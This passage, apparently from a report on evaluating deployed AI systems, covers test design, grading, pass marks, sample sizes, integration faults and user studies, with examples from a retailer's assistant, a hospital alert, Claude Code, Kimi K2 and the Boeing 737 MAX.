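
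### Imitating production conditions

Testers should access the system the way its users do, with the same instructions, filters and tools. Singapore AISI adds that the test version needs the same memory of earlier conversations, and that copies of connected tools should behave like the originals. The test environment must also be isolated so that tests do not change live records. For the retailer, this means a refund tool that accepts the same requests and returns the same error messages as the real one but sends no money.

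Testing the components separately can show why an answer is wrong. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool finds passages in the company's documents and a language model writes an answer from them. IMDA compares this to an open-book exam, in which a student may open the wrong chapter or misread the right one. The first mistake calls for better search, and the second for better instructions or a better model. Correct answers are worth checking too, because the model may have answered correctly despite receiving irrelevant passages, and may get the next question wrong.

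Resaro tested Singapore Airlines' LLM-based search assistant in partnership with IMDA. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* presents the method as a reference for others who test similar assistants. According to IMDA, the method combined several measures of accuracy with reviews by subject experts.

### Choosing graders

The cheapest grader is a rule in a computer program. A rule can check whether the assistant called the refund tool, and it gives the same result every time. Rules work badly on free text, because a rule that looks for "21 days" will fail an assistant that correctly says "three weeks". FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends checking whether a response contains or excludes certain information instead of requiring an exact match.

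People are the most reliable graders, according to Singapore AISI, but they are slow and expensive. They also disagree, especially about tone or offensiveness. A choice between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" is easier to apply consistently than a five-point scale. Having two people grade some of the same answers shows how much the graders disagree.

Testers can also use a language model as the judge by giving it written criteria. It recognises paraphrases and can grade thousands of answers. But it may grade the same answer differently on another run, give longer answers higher grades, or share the weaknesses of the model it is grading. Developers can train a judge for one specific quality, such as whether an answer follows from a source. This judge is more consistent, but it costs more to build and may not be useful for anything else.

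An inaccurate judge distorts the score in a predictable way. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and also 30% of bad ones (both figures are invented). If 80% of the assistant's answers are good, the judge will accept

0.95 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = 82%.

Suppose an automated judge passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If 80% of a system's answers are good, its score will be 82%. If a later version gives only 70% good answers, the score will be 75.5%, so a 10-point fall in quality will appear as a 6.5-point fall. To estimate the judge's error rates, staff can grade a random sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. They can then correct the score, here by subtracting 0.30 and dividing by 0.65, the difference between the two pass rates.

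A long answer may be only partly right, so IMDA suggests splitting it into separate claims and calculating two figures. Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that are correct, and completeness is the share of the expected claims that it made correctly. If the expected answer about returning headphones has six claims and the assistant makes five, of which four are correct, precision is 80% and completeness is 67%. IMDA thinks a question-answering application may put precision first, since users can ask again. That is reasonable for opening hours but less so for refunds, because a customer who doesn't know that they must pay for return shipping has no reason to ask about it.

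The Singapore Academy of Law and IMDA used several of these methods to test a tool that summarises court judgments. They measured how much the wording of its summaries overlapped with that of reference summaries, checked whether each sentence reflected the judgment, and had people review the results. The deployed version highlights paragraphs that the source supports only weakly.

### Setting pass marks

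Organisations should agree on pass marks before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. For some failures, the only sensible limit is zero. IMDA calls these limits "hard gates" and applies them to failures such as illegal content and dangerous answers about self-harm. If the test finds even one, the developer has to fix it and test again.

Most other failures are tolerable at some rate. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, sets a default mark of 95% safe responses, on the reasoning that most users are harmless and no application can resist every inventive attack. Agencies can change this mark. But an answer that could seriously mislead citizens requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

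Where there is no obvious target score, an organisation can compare the system with the people who do the work now, with an earlier version, or with a similar product. The comparison with people is often the most informative, but the organisation has to measure their performance rather than assume it. A retailer that demands 98% accuracy from its assistant may find that its staff achieve 88% on the same questions. Whoever grades the answers should not know which ones came from the assistant. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 30* suggests comparing a system with an earlier version by running both on the same historical data.

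British government testers have published example targets, such as 90% accuracy and an average response time under one second, in a sample scorecard in Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025). Departments are free to set their own targets. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) describes the framework as a shared baseline that any department can adapt.

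Someone has to read the failures even when a system passes, because a system that is right 99% of the time may still be unacceptable if the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous. IMDA allows organisations to change a pass mark after a test if they document evidence for the change, for example that another safeguard catches the error. This is sensible but also an obvious loophole, so the person who wants to launch the system should not be the one who approves the change.

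Pass marks can also lose their value once people work towards them. Marks reports that NIST's draft warns of this problem, known as Goodhart's law. If developers repeatedly adjust the assistant until it passes the same 200 cases, its score on those cases will rise faster than its performance with customers. The retailer should therefore keep some cases hidden from the developers.

### How many cases are enough?

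A test score is an estimate from a sample. If a share *p* of *n* cases passes, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*].

For a score of 80% on 200 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. A retailer that needs to be confident that the true rate is at least 80% should therefore require a score of about 86% on a test of this size. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

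The formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true failure rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect result on 300 cases therefore rules out failure rates much above 1%, but not a rate of 1% or less. After *n* cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Cases | Margin of error for a score of 80% | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
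|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | 5.8% |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 1.5% |
| 300 | ±4.5 points | 1.0% |
| 800 | ±2.8 points | 0.4% |

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. These numbers are enough to find common faults but not to rule out rare ones. Detecting a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. IMDA suggests roughly 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure. For very rare and very harmful failures, it is usually better to limit what the system can do, for example by capping refunds.

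These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble real use. Two hundred cases made from 40 questions in five wordings each contain less information than 200 different questions. If the assistant always gets all five wordings of a question right or all five wrong, the test has effectively 40 cases and a margin of 12 points. Repeating the same cases shows how much the answers vary from run to run, but it does not cover any new questions.

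Comparisons need even larger samples. If the assistant scores 85% and staff score 80% on separate sets of 200 cases, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so the assistant may not be better. Giving both the same cases usually reduces the uncertainty.

### A test plan for the customer-service assistant

Suppose the retailer lets its assistant refund up to $50 without asking staff. The Context Brief records four concerns. The customer-service manager fears that staff will spend more time repairing conversations than the assistant saves. The finance department worries about refunds the company does not owe, and the legal department worries about customers seeing each other's orders. Phone staff mention parcels marked "delivered" that have not arrived. The retailer turns these concerns into the following test, with illustrative numbers.

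| Cases | Number | Grader | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about orders and returns, drawn at random from last year's chats | 200 | Language-model judge, using expected answers written by staff | 189 acceptable |
| Refund requests that the policy allows | 50 | Rule that checks the amount sent to the refund tool | 45 correct |
| Refund requests that the policy forbids, including pleading and false claims of authority | 300 | Rule that detects any payment | No payments |
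| Attempts to see another customer's details | 300 | Rule that searches for invented names and addresses | No disclosures |
| Requests the assistant should decline or hand over, including 20 safety complaints | 100 | Staff | 90 handled properly, and all 20 safety complaints passed to a person |

The retailer wants at least 90% of ordinary answers to be acceptable. It sets the pass mark at 189 out of 200 (94.5%) because the lower end of the margin of error around that score is just above 90%. An unnecessary refusal counts as a failure, since an assistant that declines everything would otherwise look safe. The 50 allowed refunds are only a rough check, because with 45 correct, the true rate could be from about 79% to 96%.

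The tests use a copy of the order database filled with invented customers, the real returns policy, and a refund tool that doesn't pay out any money. Some invented parcels are marked "delivered" but are still at the depot. The technical staff record the version of the language model, the instructions and the settings, because the results apply only to that combination. They run all the cases three times. The lowest score has to reach the pass mark, and a forbidden payment or disclosure in any run is a failure.

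Two employees independently grade a random 60 of the 200 ordinary answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, then settle any differences. If the judge's verdicts differ from their grades on more than three answers, staff grade all 200. Employees also read 30 of the privacy cases, since a rule that searches for names will miss an answer like "your neighbour's parcel arrives on Tuesday". Before the test starts, someone who did not write the plan checks it for mistakes, as the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27* requires of Australian government agencies.

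The customer-service manager then chooses one of the three outcomes in Boban's framework: launch, launch with conditions, or rework. If the assistant fails only on refunds, the retailer could launch it with the refund tool switched off. If it makes even one forbidden payment, the developers fix the cause and the retailer writes new cases for the next test. Passing the old 300 cases would no longer support the 1% limit, because the developers have worked on them.

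Even a perfect result on the prepared cases would not show how long staff take to sort out a conversation that the assistant has handed over, which is the manager's concern. The retailer has to measure that time in a live trial and compare it with a figure from before the launch.

### Can results from tailored tests be compared?

Another retailer can learn very little from a score of 94.5% on this plan, because its own policy, customers and test cases are different. If every organisation designs its own test, buyers cannot rank products by their published scores, regulators cannot combine results, and many organisations repeat the same work. Singapore AISI lists comparability as an open problem in system testing and calls for shared reporting standards that allow comparison without oversimplifying the context.

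Under such a standard, each organisation could keep its own test cases, but all would disclose the same facts about them. These might include where the cases came from, how many there were, who graded them, how often the graders were wrong, and when the organisation set its pass marks. A score of 90% at one retailer would still not be equivalent to 90% at another, but a reader could judge whether two scores differ because of the systems or because of the tests.

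Some of this work has begun in Europe. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) presents open-source software that assembles a separate set of tests for each system but stores the results in a common format. An early pilot tried out the common format and the reporting, and led to an improvement in the system being tested. The pilot did not establish that results from different organisations are comparable.

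Organisations could also share some test cases. Attempts to extract another customer's address, for example, would be much the same at any retailer. IMDA is assembling common benchmarks and hopes they will eventually support public rankings of applications. Rankings would make applications easy to compare, but would also encourage developers to optimise for the shared cases.

The objection matters less to a deployer than to a regulator or a researcher. A retailer choosing between two assistants can run both on its own 200 cases and will learn more from that than from any published ranking. For research across sites, the four-hospital study of Epic's second sepsis model suggests a workable compromise, which is to apply a shared method to each hospital's own patients.

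That required a single research team with access to all four sites. Separate organisations would need a common standard, and the existing proposals are at an early stage. NIST's proposed documentation standard is further along than its proposed testing standard, but it covers models and datasets, not the results of local tests.

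## What must be checked when the AI is connected to other systems?

Before anyone can carry out a test plan like the retailer's, an integrator has to build a working assistant from a language model and several other programs. The integrator writes the model's instructions, converts data into a form the model accepts, connects the tools, sets time limits and filters, and decides what happens when a part stops working. For the hospital alert, the integrator has to get vital signs from the record system to the risk predictor, and the resulting score to a nurse's screen or phone.

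A good model can produce bad output if it is poorly connected to other systems. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, define an integration failure as one in which every component works to its own specification but the components fail together. In practice, they count a defect as an integration failure if developers could reduce it by changing only how the components interact, without retraining the model. They examined 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a document search and found 546 such defects. In 83 of the applications, the code did not properly check the format of the model's input, and 85 could send the model more text than it accepts. Many of the defects could be fixed with a small change to the code. About 40% of the applications were less than a year old in May 2024, so mature commercial products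 may have fewer defects.

### How a connection can break a sound model

Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error in a benchmark on the company's own service. An engineer then ran it on vLLM, an open-source program for hosting language models, where only 218 of more than 1,200 potential tool calls worked. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the failures to three mismatches. vLLM dropped a setting that marks where the model's reply should begin, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool. It also turned an empty text field into a list, which appeared in the prompt as stray characters. Finally, it rejected tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format.

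After repairs, about 1,000 calls worked. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that were not available for the current request. Moonshot's own service uses a filter to prevent such calls and corrects irregular identifiers before they reach the model. The perfect score was therefore for the model plus this extra software, which people who downloaded the model did not get. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the official service and other hosts. The developer has since published checks that hosting companies can run in about 15 hours on two large servers. A retailer is unlikely to run these itself, but it can ask its host for the results.

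Instructions and default settings can cause trouble too. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the software around the model:

- Engineers lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons, because long pauses had made the program appear frozen.
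- A change that should have cleared old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, went on clearing it at every later turn. The assistant became forgetful and repetitive.
- A new instruction limited the length of the assistant's messages. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them.

The second change had passed code reviews, tests of individual parts and end-to-end tests. It affected only sessions that had been idle, which made the fault hard to reproduce.

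*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 bug reports from four open-source agent projects, all concerning failures that depended on both the model's response and how the surrounding software handled it. In one case, the software stopped a command that had run past its time limit, but a leftover process kept a channel open and the agent was left waiting indefinitely. In another, the software automatically shortened a long conversation and left out the edits the agent had already made, so the agent drew up a new plan as if it had just started.

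Such faults often give no sign that anything is wrong. Of the 255 bugs, 108 produced a wrong result without an error message, and 71 caused a crash. The true share of silent errors is probably higher, since people can report only the faults they notice.

A better model would prevent some of these bugs, such as those in which the model ignored an instruction, but not all of them. In one case, a model wrote a valid description of a code change, but the description contained backticks, and the command line treated the words between them as a command and removed them. Better models can also help engineers find integration faults. When Anthropic gave two of its models the code changes that caused the memory fault, along with the related code, only the newer model found the bug.

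Filters and the handling of missing data also need checking. Suppose the retailer's content filter blocks violent language. If a customer writes that a kitchen knife snapped and cut her hand, the filter may block the message, and staff will never see the safety complaint. On the ward, if the feed of vital signs fails and the screen keeps showing the last score, a nurse may be reassured by a number that is three hours old.

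People may agree that something is broken but disagree about where to repair it. In 168 of the reports that Chen and colleagues studied, users either wrote a fix for the software around the model or complained about that software. The projects' developers accepted a fix to the software in 62 cases, attributed the problem to the model in 39, and took no clear position or did not respond in the other 154. An integrator who depends on such a project may therefore have to add a safeguard without waiting for a repair.

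### How small error rates add up

Suppose a refund request passes through five steps. The assistant finds the order, retrieves the right part of the returns policy, works out what the company owes, sends the amount to the refund tool and records the payment. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, and failures at different steps are independent, all five succeed together

0.98⁵ = 90.4% of the time.

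If a request must pass through five steps, and each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, almost one request in ten goes wrong. The team responsible for each step can still truthfully report 98% success. With ten such steps, the overall success rate falls to 82%. For the five-step chain to succeed 98% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time.

Failures are seldom fully independent. If five steps each succeed 98% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 90% of the time when no two steps fail on the same request, and 98% of the time when all five fail on the same few awkward requests. This range holds only if each step still reaches 98% inside the chain. Engineers may have measured the policy search on tidy questions, whereas in use it receives whatever the previous step produced. Microsoft's smart glasses for blind children show how far off an estimate based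 on separate components can be. A chain can also do better than the calculation suggests if a later step catches earlier mistakes. The integrator has to measure the whole chain to know how often it succeeds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people in total. One crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS did not use machine learning, but the accidents are a well-documented example of failed integration.

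In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor caused MCAS to force the plane into repeated nose dives, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Because MCAS relied on that one sensor, it had no fallback when the data was wrong. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, listed this reliance as a safety issue in its review of the aircraft, along with the way MCAS repeated its commands after a reset.

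Business Jet Traveler reports that an alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's angle-of-attack readings disagreed also did not work on some 80% of the fleet. Regulators had certified this alert as a standard feature, but according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, it depended on an optional display indicator.

The design also relied on assumptions about pilots. Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. The crews of the two aircraft faced several alarms at once. The NTSB, which investigates accidents in the US, found that what these crews experienced differed from what had been assumed when the plane was certified. Aerospace America reported that the NTSB recommended tests that consider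 how every possible cockpit alert affects the way pilots recognize and respond to problems.

Aviation already required audits of how aircraft systems fit together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review by Davis, Martin and Moon, identifies three conditions for such audits. The auditors must be independent and come from outside the company. They must follow a traceable procedure based on a standard or certification scheme. The evidence must come from the same level as the requirement, so a requirement for the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft, even if each part has done well separately.

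These conditions did not prevent the crashes. In 2015 a Boeing employee who represented the FAA's interests asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with that weakness. Requiring integration audits therefore has limited use unless the people who find a fault can stop the product from going into service.

### What audits of AI integration cover

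Davis and colleagues wanted to know whether AI has anything comparable. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on audits that look beyond the model to its connections. They sort these connections into three sites and give a hospital example of each:

- **Inter-component integration** concerns links inside one AI system. An audit might check whether patient records pick up formatting errors on their way to a diagnostic model.
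- **System-environment integration** concerns one system and its surroundings. An audit might examine how doctors use the system's recommendations when deciding which patients to treat first.
- **Multi-system integration** concerns links between AI systems. An audit might follow a language model's summaries of patient records into a separate model that predicts risk.

Most of the 58 documents assess familiar qualities, such as technical performance (69.0%). Some authors claim to audit a system but measure only the model. The review found three qualities specific to integration. Compatibility, assessed in only six documents (10.3%), means that the connecting mechanisms work together, for example that software versions match and older systems can still transfer data. Completeness, in five (8.6%), means that a process has all the parts it needs. For example, a model that uses patients' country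 of origin needs data that can represent every relevant country. Oversight, in four (6.9%), means that someone has clear authority over decisions and uses it.

Most of the documents (65.5%) also propose an audit approach rather than apply an existing one. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard, and only about a quarter discuss involving outside vendors, who often hold the information an auditor needs. The researchers searched academic databases in November 2024 and left out technical standards, so they will have missed newer work and tests that companies keep private. Even so, an integrator looking for a proven method to copy would have found few.

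### One model in eight configurations

Some of an integrator's choices look harmless, such as whether to include examples in the instructions or ask for answers in a fixed format. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested how much these choices matter by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared the model's labels with those of human coders.

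The standard configuration gave the model descriptions of the topics, a rule for choosing among them and six examples, and asked for the answer in a structured format. Of the seven alternatives, one removed the examples and another removed both the rule and the examples. Two asked for reasoning before the label, one added the historical period, one added the questioner's party, and one requested free text. One answer was missing, which left 1,199 questions for the comparison.

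| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the eight configurations | 68.2% to 70.3% |
| Questions with different labels across configurations | 291 (24.3%) |
| Questions that some configurations labelled as the human coders did and others did not | 215 (17.9%) |
| Questions with one label from all eight that differed from the human label | 191 (15.9%) |
| Share of outputs flagged by the same review rule | 0.9% to 41.0% |

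The choice of configuration changed the label of almost a quarter of the questions, although none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. An integrator who compared only the accuracy scores would miss these changes. In 2006, for instance, an MP asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. Five configurations filed the question under law and crime and three under social welfare. However, the same five topics were the most common under every configuration, although the top two changed places under three of them.

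Keeping only the answers on which several configurations agree can raise measured accuracy without improving any labels. When Yorke did this with eight configurations, the standard configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, but only because 291 questions were no longer counted. About one in five of the remaining answers still differed from the human label. All eight configurations used the same model, so they often made the same mistakes.

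Some answers also changed between identical runs. Yorke ran the standard configuration five times with the randomness setting at zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the labels, and the label changed at least once for 65 questions (5.4%).

The review rule flagged an answer for a person to check if its score was below 0.99. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any topic code at a chosen point in its output. Under the standard configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and 83.6% of the rest were correct. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the rest were correct, almost the same as for all the answers. Across the eight configurations, an office would have had to review from 9 to 410 of every 1,000 answers.

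Yorke warns that when the reasoning comes first, the program may have read the score before the model reached its final answer. The result may therefore reflect an integration fault, in which a new instruction disables a review rule written for the old output format. It does not show that reasoning makes a model overconfident.

The experiment is also limited to one task and one older model, and the human labels are themselves judgements. Yorke planned to compare 17 configurations but lost the raw outputs, and usable results survived for only eight. The unchanged repeats took place in September 2026, about five months after the main experiment, under a model name that did not fix the exact version. Each alternative configuration disagreed with the standard one on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, compared with 2.78% for the unchanged repeats, but some of that difference may come from changes over time.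 This does not affect the 24.3% figure, which compares the April configurations with one another. A newer model might vary less, but an integrator would have to repeat the comparison on the organisation's own task to find out.

### What an integrator should test

These faults call for five kinds of test: tests of the components, the whole chain, repeated runs, the failure of each dependency, and the system after every change. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers many of these tests. It recommends checking before integration that the receiving system is stable and that the AI component has completed its own tests on realistic inputs. Engineers then connect the parts in stages and test after each one. The retailer could connect the order database first, then the policy search, and the refund tool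 last. If answers got worse after the second stage, the technical staff would know to start with the policy search.

An end-to-end test follows a case from the first input to the last effect. For the hospital alert, a tester enters worsening vital signs for an invented patient and measures how long the warning takes to reach the nurse's phone. The tester also checks that the warning names the right patient and shows the current score. The retailer's tests should include very long conversations and conversations that a customer resumes after a few hours, since short, new conversations may not reveal faults in how the system handles earlier messages.

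To test dependencies, the integrator breaks each one on purpose. The examples below are illustrative.

| Dependency | Fault to introduce | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's feed of vital signs | Stop it for an hour | The screen marks the score as out of date, and staff assess patients without it |
| Hospital's temperature readings | Send one in the wrong unit | The system rejects the value and reports the error |
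| Hospital's messaging service | Block outgoing messages | The warning arrives by another route |
| Retailer's order database | Delay its replies by a minute | The assistant says it cannot see the order and offers a person |
| Retailer's refund tool | Return an error after paying | The assistant does not pay again |
| Retailer's language model | Return an empty answer | The customer's message passes to staff |

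The last two faults resemble ones that Chen and colleagues found. In 33 of their cases, an agent kept repeating the same or an equivalent action, which would be expensive if the action were a refund. In another case, a program received an empty answer from the model and silently dropped the user's latest message.

Repeated runs give the integrator a baseline for judging the effect of a change. If Yorke's rates applied to the retailer's 200 ordinary questions, two runs of the same configuration would differ on about 6 answers, and a new configuration would differ from the old one on 10 to 23. Staff should read the answers that changed even if the total score is the same.

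Regression tests repeat earlier cases after a change, even one as small as a single line of instructions, to check that nothing has become worse. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's central instructions and removes lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. It also introduces riskier changes gradually and wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have.

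The retailer cannot match this, and its 200 questions are too few to detect a small decline reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, it would need about 2,900 separate cases for each version. Giving both versions the same cases reduces the number, but gradual release and close attention to complaints will still catch some faults that the tests miss. The retailer should also fix the model version where its supplier allows this, so that the model does not change without a test. (A supplier may still withdraw that version later.)

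Acceptance testing in finance focuses more on the decision to launch. FINOS wants the business owners, users, developers, and risk and security staff to agree on the criteria beforehand, including how the system should handle invalid inputs and failures. The team has to fix any serious faults and test again before launch. The business owner then signs a document approving the system and acknowledging any remaining risks.

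The defence guidebook gives more help with the engineering. It covers changes in performance between stages, records of software and data versions, and monitoring after the system enters service, when something as minor as a dirty camera lens can make an AI component less effective. It is written for government test teams, and its first edition leaves most questions about generative AI to later editions. A separate Department of Defense document, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), assigns responsibilities for operational testing. A retailer or hospital could follow the guidebook's staged approach while building its system and use a signed acceptance decision like FINOS's before launch. The person who signs should see the results of the failure tests as well as the average score, because an average over ordinary cases does not cover what happens when the order database stops responding.

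## What do tests with real users show?

A hospital alert can pass every test in the previous section and still change nothing for patients. The right score may reach the right nurse's phone on time, but the nurse also has to notice the warning, judge whether it is correct, and get help. Tests with users measure whether nurses do these things.

### Why two accuracy figures do not give a third

Suppose an AI system is right in a share *a* of cases and a person reviews every answer. The person keeps a share *k* of the right answers and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones. Together they are right in

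*a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

of cases. Neither *k* nor *c* appears in a test of the system alone or of the person alone. If the system is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones, the combined accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5%. This is slightly worse than the system without the reviewer.

A reviewer who wrongly changes 5% of this system's right answers has to correct more than 45% of its errors to improve its accuracy. If the system were right 98% of the time, the same reviewer could not improve its accuracy, because correcting every error would add only two percentage points and the mistaken changes would remove almost five. The formula counts all errors equally, so a reviewer may still be worth having if the corrected errors are the dangerous ones.

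Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite two studies in which AI alone did better than doctors, whether or not the doctors used it. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one.

### Ways of testing with users

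| Design | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usability session with a few people | Where users get stuck or misread the screen | How common the problem is, and what happens after weeks of use |
| Simulated AI whose quality the testers control | How users react when the system improves, worsens or varies | How the real model behaves |
| Large panel doing realistic tasks | The range of ways people use, work around or abandon a system | The deployer's own staff, records and workload |
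| Randomised experiment on prepared cases | Whether access to the AI changed people's answers | Queues, interruptions and real consequences |
| Randomised trial in real work | Whether the AI changed the results of the work | Why it did, and whether a newer version would do the same |

Testers can simulate an AI system before anyone has built it. In Human-AI Integration Testing (HINT), they recruit people online to use a prototype over several sessions, with answers the testers have prepared. *HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022), a study by Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, tried this with two features of an email program. One improved the search results, and the other marked messages that mentioned an event. Each participant completed two sessions without AI and then four with it. The researchers recruited 400 participants for eight tests and used data from 313.

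In some tests, the AI's quality changed after the second AI session. The better event detector found 80% of the events, and 80% of its flags were correct. For the worse one, both figures were 50%. Participants accepted fewer of the detector's suggestions when it got worse, but did not accept correspondingly more when it got better. Users of the search feature responded to changes in both directions. If ward staff behave like the event detector's users, and a hospital launches its alert with a badly chosen threshold, correcting the threshold later may not lead staff to accept more of the alerts.

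The sessions without AI were necessary. In one comparison, the group that would later receive the better detector did worse than the other group before either had any AI. By the end the two groups performed about equally well, so the group with the better detector had improved more. A test of final performance alone would have missed this and suggested that the detector's quality made no difference.

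Users' trust and reliance can keep changing over many more sessions than HINT included. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments that follow people through repeated use, since a single average can hide early distrust or growing reliance.

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to work on a larger scale. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes remote panels in which thousands of people would do realistic tasks with commercial AI products. The software would log whether participants used the AI, how many steps they took, when they overrode it and whether they went back to their old way of working. Participants would also describe what happened in their own words. An automated script would do the same tasks so that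 researchers could compare its results with those of real people.

FRAME's white paper presents a plan but no trial results. A retailer might learn from its panels how customers in general phrase complaints or when they give up on a chatbot. A hospital would learn less, because the panel members are not its nurses and FRAME replaces tasks that could cause harm with stand-ins. Schwartz and Waters also describe a workplace study whose findings would not have come from a benchmark or an hour in a usability laboratory. In that study, generative AI led employees to handle more tasks at once and take on a wider range of work, which made their days more intense and fragmented.

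### Three kinds of test on the same applications

NIST's ARIA pilot, some of whose scores appeared earlier, put the same applications through three levels of testing. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe seven applications from five organisations and three tasks:

- **TV Spoilers**: discuss a television series without revealing the plot. This stood in for protecting confidential information.
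- **Meal Planner**: suggest meals that fit a person's diet and preferences. This stood in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder**: help plan a trip. This stood in for the risk of confidently stating false information.

The first level was model testing, in which an engineer ran fixed prompts. The second was red teaming, in which people tried to make the application break its rules. The third was field testing, in which people used the application for their own purposes, such as planning a meal they might cook, and stopped when they had what they needed. Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators assessed the conversations.

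Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain in *Branching Out* how the pilot combined these data for three of the applications. There were 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. The researchers converted every answer to the pilot's 0-to-10 risk scale, averaged the annotators' and testers' scores at each level, and used the worst level's score as the application's overall score.

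| Risk score | Travel planner | Television application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Field testing, annotators only | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers only | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

The overall scores were 2.88, 4.29 and 6.30, each from a different level of testing. NIST warns against comparing the columns because each represents a different application and task. The meal planner's high score came from a script of only eight prompts.

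Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the meal planner did so much better with field testers. The testers may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real requests. The pilot's results cannot show which of these explanations apply, but some of the detailed scores suggest that users do overlook problems. Annotators who reviewed the field sessions scored the meal planner 5.12 for out-of-date information, while the testers scored it 2.03 for inaccuracy.

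Field testers gave the television application 0.0 for revealing spoilers, the best possible score, but annotators of the same sessions gave it 3.26 for breaking its rules. The rules also forbade withholding harmless information, and users would find that hard to notice. Across the whole pilot, annotators recorded 741 judgements on whether an application had broken a rule, and even they could not decide in 111 of them (15%).

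The pilot had 19 field testers and gave no margins of error, so these scores are imprecise. The pilot is more useful to deployers as a model for their own tests. The retailer could ask customers whether the assistant's answers were right and have staff check the same answers. Comparing the two sets of judgments would show how far the retailer can rely on customers to report mistakes.

### The public and medical chatbots

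Bean and colleagues compared language models alone, people using those models, and people without them. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

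When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group did, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

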